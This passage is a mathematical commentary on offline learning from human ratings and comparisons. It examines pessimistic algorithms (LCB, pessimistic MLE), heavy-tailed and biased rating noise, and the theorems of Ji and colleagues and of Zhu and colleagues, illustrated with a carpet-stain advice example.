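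With infinitely many actions, the greedy rule can fail forever on a single bandit. But allowing infinitely many actions does not extend the theorem in the same way, because the penalty contains the logarithm of the number of actions and would be infinite.

A larger penalty helps a great deal for datasets of realistic size, even though the theorem allows any constant in the penalty. If the developers double the penalty, the failure rate at 10,000 records drops from 74% to 0.4%. It climbs back above a third only at around a hundred million records, with $10^{16}$ possible answers. The logarithm eventually outgrows any multiple of its own square root, but a developer with a fixed budget for ratings may never have a dataset large enough for that to matter.

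### A penalty that grows as fast as the errors

If the learner knows $q$, the repair is to let the penalty grow at the right speed. Theorem 3 of Ji and colleagues uses

$$b_m=c\,\sqrt{\frac{V\log^{q}(SA/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $c$ is a suitable constant. For $q=2$ and one rating, this is a multiple of $\log(SA/\delta)$, like the last column of the first table. LCB then has a guarantee under partial coverage. With one state and unbiased ratings the loss is of order $\sqrt{C^\star V\log^{q}(A/\delta)/n}$. If the average rating is a distorted version of the true reward, the inverse of the bias function also enters the bound.

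The higher power of the logarithm is necessary for actions with few ratings and wasteful for the others. An average of many independent errors is close to normal whatever the single errors look like, so the usual penalty is about right once an action has enough ratings. Ji and colleagues use this in a corollary for noise of the form $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The penalty there has two terms:

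$$b_m=\sqrt{\frac{64\sigma^4\log(SA/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{8\sigma^2\log(SA/\delta)}{m}.$$

The second term protects against a single extreme rating and shrinks like $1/m$. The two terms are equal when $m=\log(SA/\delta)$, which is about 16 ratings for a million actions and $\delta=0.1$. With more ratings than that, the penalty is soon close to the usual one with a larger constant.

As stated, Theorem 3 does not cover the bandit that Theorem 1 uses. It requires $n$ to exceed $8\log(2SA/\delta)$ divided by the smallest positive sampling probability. On the bandit with $n^2$ actions, that probability is about $1/(2n^2)$, so $n$ would have to exceed about $16n^2\log(2n^2/\delta)$, which is impossible. This looks like a harmless oversight, because the proof needs a lower bound on the number of ratings only for the best action in each state. The best action's sampling probability can therefore replace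 the smallest one. With that change, the two-term penalty gives a loss of at most $0.37 at 100,000 records in the dollar example. The true difference is $1, so LCB must have found the best answer, whereas the usual penalty fails there 99.9% of the time.

### Does the learner need to know the shape of the noise?

Ji and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that the learner "needs to know the shape of the noise distribution". If they were right, the theorem would be a serious argument against learning from ratings at all, because nobody is likely to know that shape for human raters.

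It is possible to test the claim with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. The average of $m$ ratings with variance at most $V$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $V/(mt^2)$. The derivations from here to the end of this subsection are not in the paper. If each of the $SA$ state-action pairs gets an equal share $\delta/(SA)$ of the permitted failure probability, solving for $t$ gives the penalty

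$$b_m=\sqrt{\frac{V\,SA}{\delta\,m}}.$$

This penalty needs only the variance. The proof that LCB loses at most twice the best action's penalty applies to any valid penalty, including this one. On every fixed table with partial coverage, the guaranteed bound on the loss falls to zero at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the shape of the noise.

The weak point is the factor $SA$, which is not inside a logarithm. On the bandit of Theorem 1, the number of actions is $n^2$ and the best action has about $n/2$ ratings, so its penalty is about $\sqrt{2Vn/\delta}$, which grows with the dataset. In the dollar example with 10,000 records, the penalty is 775, and the guarantee only limits the loss to $1,550 on a $1 decision, which is too weak to be useful.

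The learner would still choose the correct action. An action with one rating has a penalty of nearly 55,000, so the best action has the highest score by a wide margin, even though that score is far below zero. (The paper's version of LCB raises negative scores to zero, which would tie all the actions, so the learner has to skip this step.) The only problem is with the bound, and it comes from treating all the actions alike.

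An uneven split removes it. Suppose that an action with $m_a$ of the $n$ ratings gets the share $\delta m_a/n$. Actions without ratings get nothing, and LCB never picks them. The shares add up to $\delta$, and for one state Chebyshev's inequality now gives

$$b(a)=\frac{1}{m_a}\sqrt{\frac{Vn}{\delta}}.$$

The number of actions has dropped out. The best action very probably has at least $n/(2C^\star)$ ratings, so the loss is at most

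$$2\,b(a^\star)\ \le\ 4C^\star\sqrt{\frac{V}{\delta n}}.$$

In the dollar example with 10,000 records, the penalty is 0.11 for the best answer and 548 for an answer with one rating. With these penalties, LCB picks the best answer with probability at least 90% for any noise with variance 3. If $\delta$ shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so does the expected loss, however fast the number of actions grows.

LCB can converge on the bandits that Ji and colleagues construct while knowing only the variance, so the learner does not need to know the shape of the noise. Their theorem is correct for penalties of the form $\sqrt{V\log(SA/\delta)/m}$, but the conclusion they draw from it is too broad. On these bandits, even a rule that picks the action with the most ratings and ignores their values would be right almost every time.

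### The median of means

The uneven penalty has two drawbacks. It grows linearly with the coverage coefficient, whereas the usual bound grows with the square root of that coefficient, and it grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$ when the developers want more certainty. The $1/\sqrt\delta$ growth is unavoidable for anyone who uses plain averages and knows only the variance.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) gives an example that shows why. Suppose a rating is 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is almost exactly 1. Among a hundred ratings, there is about a 1% chance that at least one is 100, which lifts the average to 1. Chebyshev's inequality also limits the chance of an error this large to about 1%, so it cannot be improved for the average without further assumptions.

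A different estimate avoids this by splitting the ratings of an action into groups of equal size, averaging each group, and taking the median of these averages. Suppose the nine ratings of an answer are split into the groups (2, 1, 3), (2, 40, 3) and (1, 2, 2). The plain average of all nine is 6.2. The group averages are 2, 15 and 1.7, and their median is 2. The rating of 40 affects only one group's average, so the median stays at 2 however high that rating is.

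Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove the guarantee in a few lines. With $k$ groups of $m/k$ ratings each, Chebyshev's inequality puts each group average within $2\sqrt{Vk/m}$ of the mean with a probability of at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the groups are. On average at most a quarter of them are, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that half of them are is at most $e^{-k/8}$. Choosing $k=8\log(1/\delta)$ gives an error of at most

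$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,V\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The failure probability now appears only inside a logarithm, so sharing it equally between all state-action pairs is cheap. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/(SA)$ gives a penalty that is exactly four times the usual one.

Putting this penalty into the proof for LCB gives a loss of at most $16\sqrt{C^\star V\log(A/\delta)/n}$ for one state. We again derived this combination ourselves, though the derivation is routine. With $A=n^2$ the bound still goes to zero, so it covers the bandit of Theorem 1. It has the same form as the bound for well-behaved noise, and the learner needs to know only the variance.

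Suppose there are a million answers, the best has 1,000 of 100,000 ratings, $V=3$ and $\delta=0.001$. The three penalties that need only the variance are then very different for the best answer:

| Estimate and penalty | Penalty for the best answer |
|---|---|
| Average, Chebyshev with equal shares | 1,732 |
| Average, Chebyshev with uneven shares | 17.3 |
| Median of means | 1.4 |

The median of means needs at least one rating in each group. For a million actions and $\delta=0.1$ there are 129 groups, so an action with fewer than 129 ratings gets no bound at this level of confidence, and a pessimistic learner has to leave it out. In the online setting, where the learner can keep trying actions, one algorithm by Bubeck and colleagues does the opposite. It gives an infinitely high score to any action with too few trials, so that the learner tries it again.

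Statisticians have since removed most of the excess in the constants. An estimator that Olivier Catoni introduced around 2010 lowers the 32 under the square root to 4, but the learner must know a bound on the variance to compute it. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2022 Lee and Valiant reached 2, the constant for normal noise, up to a factor that tends to 1, without needing the variance to compute the estimate. So for actions with many ratings, the usual penalty is nearly the right size even for noise with extreme values, as long as the learner subtracts it from a better estimate than the average.

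The principle predates the work of Ji and colleagues. Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2012 that a finite variance is enough for online bandit algorithms to reach losses of the same order as with sub-Gaussian noise. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) gives online contextual bandit algorithms whose loss depends mainly on the variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) studies online linear bandits in which an adversary also tampers with some of the rewards.

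The closest work on offline learning is by Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They split the dataset into parts, run an existing algorithm on each part and combine the value estimates. Extreme rewards have less effect on the median of these estimates, and a low quantile can serve as a pessimistic estimate without a formula for the penalty. On several standard benchmarks with heavy-tailed rewards, their versions of existing algorithms scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the originals. The method covers problems with many steps, where the rewards come from an environment rather than human raters. It would not help with an action that has only one rating, because that rating can appear in only one of the parts.

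Their theory also allows noise with infinite variance, provided that its moment of order $1+\alpha$ is finite for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the error of the best possible estimate then falls only like $m^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, so with $\alpha=1/2$ halving the error takes eight times as many ratings. Theorem 1 concerns an easy case by the standards of this literature, because the noise of Ji and colleagues is a polynomial in a normal variable and so has finite moments of every order.

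Robust estimates can also discard extreme scores that are accurate. Suppose that salt does nothing for 499 users out of 500 and saves a $1,000 carpet for the other. It is worth $2 per user on average, but the median of means from a few hundred ratings will almost always be 0. The guarantee still holds, because the variance of these reports is about 2,000 and the penalty is correspondingly large. A developer who used the estimate without its penalty would reject a good answer. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that ratings spread evenly around their mean.

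### Scales with end points

Most rating forms have a lowest and a highest score. Ratings on such a scale are always sub-Gaussian, and for scores between 0 and 1 the variance factor in the penalty never needs to exceed 1/4. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to stars, thumbs or marks out of ten. In the paper's example, a rating equals $r^2+r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$ for a true reward $r$ between 0 and 1. With a standard normal $\varepsilon$, 16% of ratings would be negative, which no ordinary form would accept, although no average rating is negative. Researchers who simulate raters tend to keep ratings within the scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, does so even though its simulated errors are normal.

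A bounded scale protects the learner only if the penalty uses its width. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and every user gives blotting 30. Each home remedy gets 20, except from one user in a thousand who enters 100 by mistake, so the variance of a remedy's ratings is only 6.4. There are 10,000 possible answers, and the data contain 5,000 ratings of blotting and one rating for each of 5,000 remedies. With $\delta=0.1$, a penalty based on the true variance is 12 for a remedy with one rating. About five remedies will have a score of 100, or 88 after the penalty, and LCB recommends one of them with probability above 99%. The Hoeffding penalty uses the width of the scale, which the developers know because they designed the form. It is 247 for a single rating and 3.5 for blotting, so LCB picks blotting.

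Theorem 1 therefore supports only a fairly narrow conclusion about ratings. On an open-ended scale, a single rating is almost no evidence that an answer is good, even if ratings are correct on average, and the usual penalty is too small to reflect this. A learner that knows only the variance may need a hundred or more ratings of an answer to recommend it with much confidence. Collecting that many for each of thousands of candidate answers is expensive. The constant loss, however, is due to the algorithm, since several other rules find the best action from the same ratings.

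The noise in comparisons is mild because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also has only two, so developers worried about extreme scores can switch to that format and keep collecting ratings.

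## Ratings that shift or exaggerate the true reward

So far, the average rating of an answer has equalled its true reward, so enough ratings of every answer would always reveal the best one. Biased raters remove that certainty. The simplest model of bias adds an unknown constant to each answer's reward:

$$\text{rating} = r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise averages zero. Under this model, learning can be impossible even with unlimited ratings of every answer. The table sets out the earlier example, in which raters either add 1.5 points to the long salt answer or do not.

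| Answer | Average rating | Reward and bias in world A | Reward and bias in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting | 3 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Salt | 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 | 3.5 + 0 |

If the noise is the same in both worlds, the whole distribution of ratings is the same, so no statistic computed from the ratings can distinguish the worlds. A learner who recommends salt with probability $q$ loses $q$ on average in world A and $0.5(1-q)$ in world B. Choosing $q=1/3$ minimizes the worst-case loss, which is a third of a point in either world. Better coverage would not reduce this loss, because the data already cover both answers, and neither would another algorithm.

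If the developers know that no answer's bias exceeds $\beta$ in either direction, they can add $\beta$ to every LCB penalty. The proof that LCB loses at most twice the best action's penalty still applies, but the bound now never falls below $2\beta$. The developers can be sure that the higher-rated of two answers is better exactly when their long-run average ratings differ by more than $2\beta$.

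To do better, the developers need information from outside the ratings. If they suspect that raters favour long answers, for example, they could collect ratings of a short and a long version of the same advice. The difference would estimate the length bias, which they could subtract from all the ratings. This works only if the bias follows a pattern, because if each answer has its own unrelated bias, measuring it for one answer doesn't help them correct the others.

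### Biased people and biased answers

Ji and colleagues attribute the additive model to Janowski and Pinson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, a study of how people score video clips on a five-point scale. But the bias in that line of work belongs to the rater, not to the item. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, write the score that person $i$ gives to clip $j$ as

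$$o_{ij}=\psi_j+\Delta_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\psi_j$ is the clip's true quality. A lenient person adds the same amount to every clip, so that person's ranking stays correct on average. Ji and colleagues describe the case of a single annotator and let the bias vary with the state and action. With a single annotator the original model has only one constant, which shifts all the averages together and does no harm.

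In nine sets of video ratings, Janowski and Pinson found that a typical person's bias lay between −0.6 and 0.6 points. In the largest set, with 213 people, it ranged from −0.95 to 0.90. They concluded that it is reasonable to treat the bias as a property of the person alone, although some people's scores showed irregularities, especially across different kinds of distortion. Subtracting each person's bias made the data slightly more informative. Across six experiments, 2.69% of clip pairs became statistically distinguishable and 0.08% stopped being so.

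Personal bias does become dangerous when different people rate different answers. Suppose strict raters score only the blotting answer and lenient raters score only the salt answer. The lenient raters' extra points are then indistinguishable from extra quality, so the ratings are consistent with both worlds in the table.

A rater who scores both answers can resolve this. If she gives blotting 3.4 and salt 2.4 on average, her bias cancels in the difference, and blotting is better by 1. Raters don't all have to score every answer, as long as chains of shared raters connect all the answers. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) fits such a model to incomplete data by maximum likelihood. It estimates each person's bias and inconsistency together with the quality of each clip, and gives erratic raters less weight. The fit determines quality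 only up to a common constant, which doesn't affect which answer is best. The paper sets this constant by requiring the biases to sum to zero.

Bias that changes with the item is a recognised problem in educational testing. *Rater effects*, a guest editorial, uses the term "differential rater functioning" for raters who become harsher or more lenient depending on the type of task, the criterion or the group of people they are judging, and lists it separately from other effects, such as a general impression that affects the scores on every criterion. A preference for long answers would be a bias that changes with the item, and it can reverse the order of two answers no matter how many raters share it.

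### A bias that keeps the order

Ji and colleagues rule out such reversals because they think real annotators can identify the best action on average. In their model, an action with true reward $r$ has average rating $\bar h(r)$, where $\bar h$ is the bias function. Condition 1 requires $\bar h$ to be strictly increasing, with $\bar h(0)=0$ and values within the reward range. Condition 2 restricts the shape of the noise and is also assumed in Theorem 1. Condition 3 limits how strongly $\bar h$ can distort gaps between rewards.

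The strict monotonicity assumption rules out the earlier difficulty because the same function $\bar h$ applies to every action. Two answers with equal rewards must therefore receive equal average ratings, which excludes raters who add 1.5 points to long answers.

The running example in the paper is $\bar h(r)=r^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues explain it by annotators with strong opinions, who rate poor items even lower and good items even higher than they deserve. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it, so only the first part of this description fits. Squaring does stretch the gaps between good items, because

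$$r_1^2-r_2^2=(r_1-r_2)(r_1+r_2).$$

The true gap is multiplied by the sum of the two rewards. This factor is small when both rewards are near zero and almost 2 when both are near the top of the scale.

A smaller gap takes more ratings to detect. With $m$ ratings of each answer and normal noise of variance 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$. The greedy rule picks the worse answer less than 5% of the time when the gap is more than 1.645 times that value, which means $m$ exceeds about $5.41/\text{gap}^2$.

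| True rewards | Average ratings after squaring | Ratings of each answer, without bias | Ratings of each answer, with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.01 | 540 | 54,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.36 | 540 | 450 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.81 and 1 | 540 | 150 |

Exaggeration therefore makes it much harder to choose between two poor answers and easier to choose between two good ones. A variance of 1 is large for rewards between 0 and 1. In the nine video datasets, individual scores had standard deviations of 0.43 to 1.18 points around the clips' averages, or 11% to 30% of the width of the scale. With a standard deviation of 20% of the width, the numbers in the first row fall to about 22 and 2,200, but the second is still 100 times the first.

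### Why the loss shrinks only like the fourth root

Theorem 2 of Ji and colleagues turns this difficulty into a rate. It concerns full coverage, where every state-action pair is equally likely to appear in the data, and puts LCB's expected suboptimality on some bandit at no less than a constant times

$$\bar h^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt{V/n}\right),$$

where $V$ bounds the variance of the noise and $n$ is the total number of ratings. For squared ratings the inverse is a square root, so the loss falls only like $n^{-1/4}$.

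A two-point argument, different from the paper's proof, gives the same rate for every method when the noise is normal with constant variance $V$.

1. Let two answers be worth $g$ and 0 in one world, and 0 and $g$ in the other. Choosing the wrong answer costs $g$.
2. Raters square the rewards, so the average ratings tend to $g^2$ and 0 in one world and to 0 and $g^2$ in the other.
3. With $n/2$ ratings of each answer, the difference between the averages has mean $g^2$ or $-g^2$ and standard deviation $2\sqrt{V/n}$. Its sign is the best available evidence about which world is the real one.
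4. Set $g=(V/n)^{1/4}$, so that $g^2=\sqrt{V/n}$. The mean difference is then half a standard deviation from zero, and the sign is wrong 31% of the time.

No method has a lower error rate averaged over the two worlds, so in at least one of them the expected loss is $0.31\,(V/n)^{1/4}$ or more. With a variance of 1, the losses that no method can rule out are as follows:

| Total ratings | Unbiased ratings | Squared ratings |
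|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00034 | 0.0098 |

Halving the loss takes four times as many ratings without bias and sixteen times as many with squaring.

Full coverage cannot improve this, because each answer already receives half of the data in the argument. Letting the learner choose which answer to have rated next would not help, since a rating of either answer separates the two worlds equally well. Correcting the bias does not help either, because the learner in the argument already knows $\bar h$, the variance and the value of $g$, and is uncertain only about which answer is the good one. Taking square roots of the average ratings would restore the true scale, but would magnify the errors along with the gap.

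This is a shortage of information, unlike the failures of LCB on ratings with extreme scores, but the shortage is not permanent. The worlds in the argument move closer together as $n$ grows, but for any fixed pair of answers with different rewards, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of ratings. The theorem rules out a guarantee better than $n^{-1/4}$ that covers all pairs at once.

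### Noise that vanishes together with the gap

The noise in the paper's example, $r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, has standard deviation $\sqrt3\,\sigma^2r^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$. It therefore shrinks to zero as $r$ does, and small values of $r$ are also where squaring compresses the gaps between rewards. With $\sigma=1$, an answer worth 0.1 has an average rating of 0.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.017, and an answer worth nothing is always rated exactly 0. The greedy rule then needs about eight ratings of each answer to choose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 54,000 under constant noise.

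In Corollary 2, Ji and colleagues nevertheless claim a loss of order $\sigma n^{-1/4}$ for this example. In the proof, they compare an answer worth $1/2$ with one worth $1/2+\sigma n^{-1/4}$ and conclude that the learner picks the worse answer with constant probability. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 ratings, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, and the average ratings tend to 0.25 and 0.36. The difference of 0.11 is about ten times its standard error of 0.011, so the greedy rule almost never picks the worse answer. This ratio increases as $n$ grows.

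Choosing other rewards does not rescue the claim for two answers. Let their rewards be $r_1>r_2$, with gap $g=r_1-r_2$ and $m=n/2$ ratings each. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the greedy rule picks the worse one:

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\ \le\ \frac{3\sigma^4(r_1^4+r_2^4)}{m\,(r_1^2-r_2^2)^2}\ \le\ \frac{3\sigma^4}{m\,g^2}.$$

For the last step, write $r_1^2-r_2^2$ as $g(r_1+r_2)$ and note that $r_1^4+r_2^4\le(r_1+r_2)^2$ when the rewards are at most 1. The expected loss is $g$ times this probability and also at most $g$, so it never exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{6/n}$. That is the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate. (The wording of the corollary would also admit a bandit with more actions than ratings. Every method can fail there, but it would fail with unbiased raters too.)

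If LCB is run as the paper defines it, with negative scores raised to zero, its loss on this example does shrink only at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, for a reason not given in the proof. Take two answers worth 0.2 and 0, with 5,000 ratings each, $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$. The usual penalty, computed from the largest variance that any answer could have, is 0.06. Subtracting it from the averages, which are about 0.04 and exactly 0, gives two negative scores. The algorithm raises both to zero and has to break a tie. The same happens to any two answers worth less than about 0.24, a threshold that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Without the floor at zero, the equal penalties cancel and LCB picks the better answer. The remaining slow rate therefore comes from the algorithm, and the ratings contain enough information to avoid it.

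In the video experiments, Janowski and Pinson found that scores of the same clip varied most in the middle of the scale and less at both ends, which they attributed to the scale's limits. If ratings of chatbot answers behave the same way, assuming constant noise overstates how hard it is to tell poor answers apart. The paper's example would still be wrong at the top of the scale, where it makes the noise largest.

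### A condition that rules out slower rates

The mistake in the corollary goes back to Condition 3. It consists of two inequalities, which must hold for all $r_1\ge r_2$ with fixed constants $C$ and $C'$:

$$\bar h(r_1)-\bar h(r_2)\le C\,\bar h(r_1-r_2),\qquad \bar h^{-1}(r_1)-\bar h^{-1}(r_2)\le C'\,\bar h^{-1}(r_1-r_2).$$

Ji and colleagues write that one can easily check that the squared example meets all their conditions, but it fails the inequality for $\bar h$. For rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the left side is 0.0101 and the right side is $C\times0.0001$, so $C$ would have to be at least 101. For 0.501 and 0.500, $C$ would have to be at least 1,001, and no constant is large enough for all pairs.

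No other choice of $\bar h$ can satisfy this inequality and still produce a slower rate. Divide the reward range from 0 to $R$ into $k$ equal steps. The increases of $\bar h$ over the steps add up to $\bar h(R)$, and the inequality limits each of them to $C\,\bar h(R/k)$. Hence

$$\bar h(R)\le k\,C\,\bar h(R/k),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar h(R/k)\ge\frac{\bar h(R)}{C\,k}.$$

An answer worth $R/k$ thus has an average rating of at least a fixed multiple of $1/k$. Because $\bar h$ is increasing, the same bound holds for rewards between these points, weakened by at most a factor of 2. The bias function must therefore rise at least linearly from zero, whereas $r^2$ has zero slope there. If $\bar h(x)\ge cx$, then $\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$ is at most $\sqrt{V/n}/c$, so Theorem 2 cannot give a rate slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

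Applying the same summation to the inequality for $\bar h^{-1}$ shows that $\bar h$ rises at most linearly. Together, the two inequalities bound $\bar h$ between two straight lines. Substituting those bounds into Condition 3 shows that every rated gap is within a constant factor of the true gap, so a bias that satisfies all of the paper's conditions can change the constant in the rate but not the exponent.

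The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 both use the inequality for $\bar h$. This is harmless in Theorem 1, because the gap between the best action and the others does not shrink with the sample size $n$. In the squared version of Theorem 1, where the paper uses rewards of $3/4$ and $1/2$, a constant of 5 suffices. In the squared version of Theorem 2, the gap shrinks as $n$ grows, and the required constant grows without limit.

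Theorem 2 is easily repaired by giving the worse answer a reward of zero, as the two-point argument does. The rated gap is then exactly $\bar h(g)$, so the proof no longer needs the failed inequality. With constant normal noise, every method loses at least $0.31\,\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$ in one of the two worlds, provided that $\sqrt{V/n}$ does not exceed the highest average rating. Slower rates are therefore still possible. For example, if raters cube the rewards, the loss falls like $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many ratings.

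The positive result for biased ratings still holds, because Theorem 3 and Corollary 3 need only the inequality for $\bar h^{-1}$. Squaring satisfies this inequality, since $\sqrt{r_1}-\sqrt{r_2}\le\sqrt{r_1-r_2}$. Corollary 3 uses the two-term penalty for extreme scores and gives LCB a guarantee of order $n^{-1/4}$ for the squared example, even under partial coverage.

This guarantee is much weaker than what is achievable for the paper's noise. With two equally covered answers, $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, it limits the loss to 0.1 only after about 250 million ratings, while the Chebyshev bound above limits the greedy rule's expected loss to 0.1 after 600 ratings.

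### Rewards that differ between users

Ji and colleagues assume that an action has one fixed reward in each state. Suppose instead that salt works perfectly for half of the users and not at all for the others, and nothing in the prompt shows which group a user belongs to. Salt's reward is then 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.5, while blotting is worth 0.6 to everyone. If each user's rating is the square of the reward, salt's ratings average 0.5 and blotting's average 0.36. The average ratings therefore favor salt, although blotting has the higher mean reward and each user's ratings rank the two actions in the order of that user's own rewards.

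This happens because squaring the rewards before averaging them favours answers with variable results. A bias that flattens the top of the scale, such as a square root, would favour reliable answers instead. The same reversal can occur when a developer must choose one style of answer for several prompts, because a style that is excellent on some prompts and useless on others gets too high an average rating.

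Given the bias function and noiseless ratings, a learner could recover 0.5 and 0.6 by taking the square root of each rating before averaging. With noisy ratings, this correction introduces new errors.

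## Four actions with shared features, where pessimism succeeds and the best fit fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy rule can fail even on comparisons under the BTL model, which have neither extreme scores nor bias. Their Theorem 3.9 uses one state and four actions. The actions share features, so the learner can estimate the reward of an action that no rater has judged.

The paper gives the features only as vectors. They fit the carpet question if the first feature marks answers that recommend bleach and the second marks answers written as numbered steps:

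| Action | Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bleach, in numbered steps | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | Bleach, in one sentence | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | Cold water, in one sentence | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | Cold water, in numbered steps | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are $\theta^\star=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, so recommending bleach subtracts a point and numbered steps add a tenth of a point. No action has the third feature, and its weight is included only so that the weights sum to zero. The learner is given the features and the fact that the weight vector has length at most 2.

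Raters make $n$ comparisons. In $n-1$ of them they choose between the two bleach answers, and in the other they choose between the one-sentence bleach answer and the one-sentence cold water answer. No rater sees action 4.

### Why the best fit recommends bleach

The two bleach answers differ only in the numbered steps, so comparing them provides evidence about $\theta_2$ alone. The single other comparison provides evidence about $\theta_1$ alone. Under the BTL model, the rater prefers bleach in that comparison with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27%. Suppose this happens, and let $k$ be the number of times that action 1 beats action 2. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the log-likelihood is

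$$k\log\sigma(\theta_2)+(n-1-k)\log\sigma(-\theta_2)+\log\sigma(\theta_1).$$

Only the last term contains $\theta_1$, and it keeps rising as $\theta_1$ grows. A single comparison therefore pushes the estimate of $\theta_1$ as high as the limit on the weights allows. The estimate is about 1.36 when the estimate of $\theta_2$ is 0.1, but the true value of $\theta_1$ is −1. The estimated rewards of the four actions are then 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.1, so the greedy rule recommends bleach in numbered steps.

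Recommending bleach adds $\hat\theta_1$ to the estimated reward of either version, so the greedy rule picks a bleach answer exactly when $\hat\theta_1$ is positive. The loss is then at least 1. For large $n$ the expected loss is about 0.27, while the theorem's lower bound is 0.1. The theorem covers every $n$ above 1, but one step of the paper's proof assumes more than 500 comparisons. In small datasets the limit on the weights can force $\hat\theta_1$ below zero even though bleach won. A direct calculation shows that the chance of this is never above about 2%, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 from $n=2$ onwards.

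The same paper proves that the MLE converges to the true weights. This is compatible with the learner's failure because Lemma 3.1 measures the error in a norm that weights each direction by how much of the data bears on it. The error in $\theta_1$ is 2.36, but only a fraction $1/n$ of the data concerns $\theta_1$, so it contributes $2.36/\sqrt n$ to the norm. The learner still recommends bleach after a million comparisons, when that contribution is only 0.002.

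### A dataset that changes with the sample size

The proof of Theorem 3.9 keeps the bandit fixed but uses a different sampling distribution for each sample size $n$, because the share of bleach-against-water comparisons is $1/n$. It therefore establishes the weaker claim in the earlier distinction, that for every sample size there is a bad problem. The theorem is worded as if a single sampling distribution produced the failure at every $n$.

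If the bleach-against-water comparisons made up a fixed 1% of the data, 1,100 records would contain about eleven of them, and a majority of those eleven would favour bleach only about 5% of the time. At 10,000 records there would be about a hundred, and the greedy rule would almost never recommend bleach. Anyone who can still collect data can therefore easily repair the failure. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new comparisons by finding the pair of actions whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

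A small change to the example does produce a failure at every sample size with a fixed distribution. Suppose raters never compare bleach with water. Then the likelihood does not depend on $\theta_1$, and many weight vectors fit equally well. Zhu and colleagues let the learner choose any of them, so it can end up recommending bleach no matter how many comparisons of the two bleach answers it sees. This variant isn't in the paper.

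### Pessimistic MLE, step by step

The pessimistic method starts from the same estimate and changes only how the learner uses it.

1. Find the weights $\hat\theta$ that maximise the likelihood.
2. For each comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two actions. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which records how much data bears on each direction.
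3. Form the set of weights that are still plausible. It is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions with many comparisons and wide in the others:

$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\ \le\ f,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability, $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify, and $\gamma$ is a factor that depends on the range of the rewards.

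4. Give each action the lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to it. This works out as the estimated reward minus a penalty:

$$\langle\hat\theta,\phi(a)\rangle-f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(a)\big\|_2.$$

5. Choose the action with the highest score. With several states, choose the policy with the highest score, using its average features over the states.

(The general version adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, in case some direction has no data at all. The paper also keeps the weights within the length limit, which the formula in step 4 ignores, but this does not change any of the choices below.)

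In the example, the feature differences are (0, 1, 0) in $n-1$ comparisons and (1, 0, 0) in one, up to sign. Hence

$$\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac1n,\ \frac{n-1}{n},\ 0\Big).$$

The zero belongs to the feature that no action has, so the learner can ignore it. Action 4 has features (0, 1, 0), and its penalty is $f\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is nearly $f$ and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. (The paper prints $n/(n-1)$ without the root, which makes no difference for large $n$.) The data cover action 4 because numbered steps add the same amount to a water answer as to a bleach answer, and raters have judged that amount many times. This depends entirely on the linear model. If people liked steps only in dangerous instructions, the comparisons would give no evidence about action 4.

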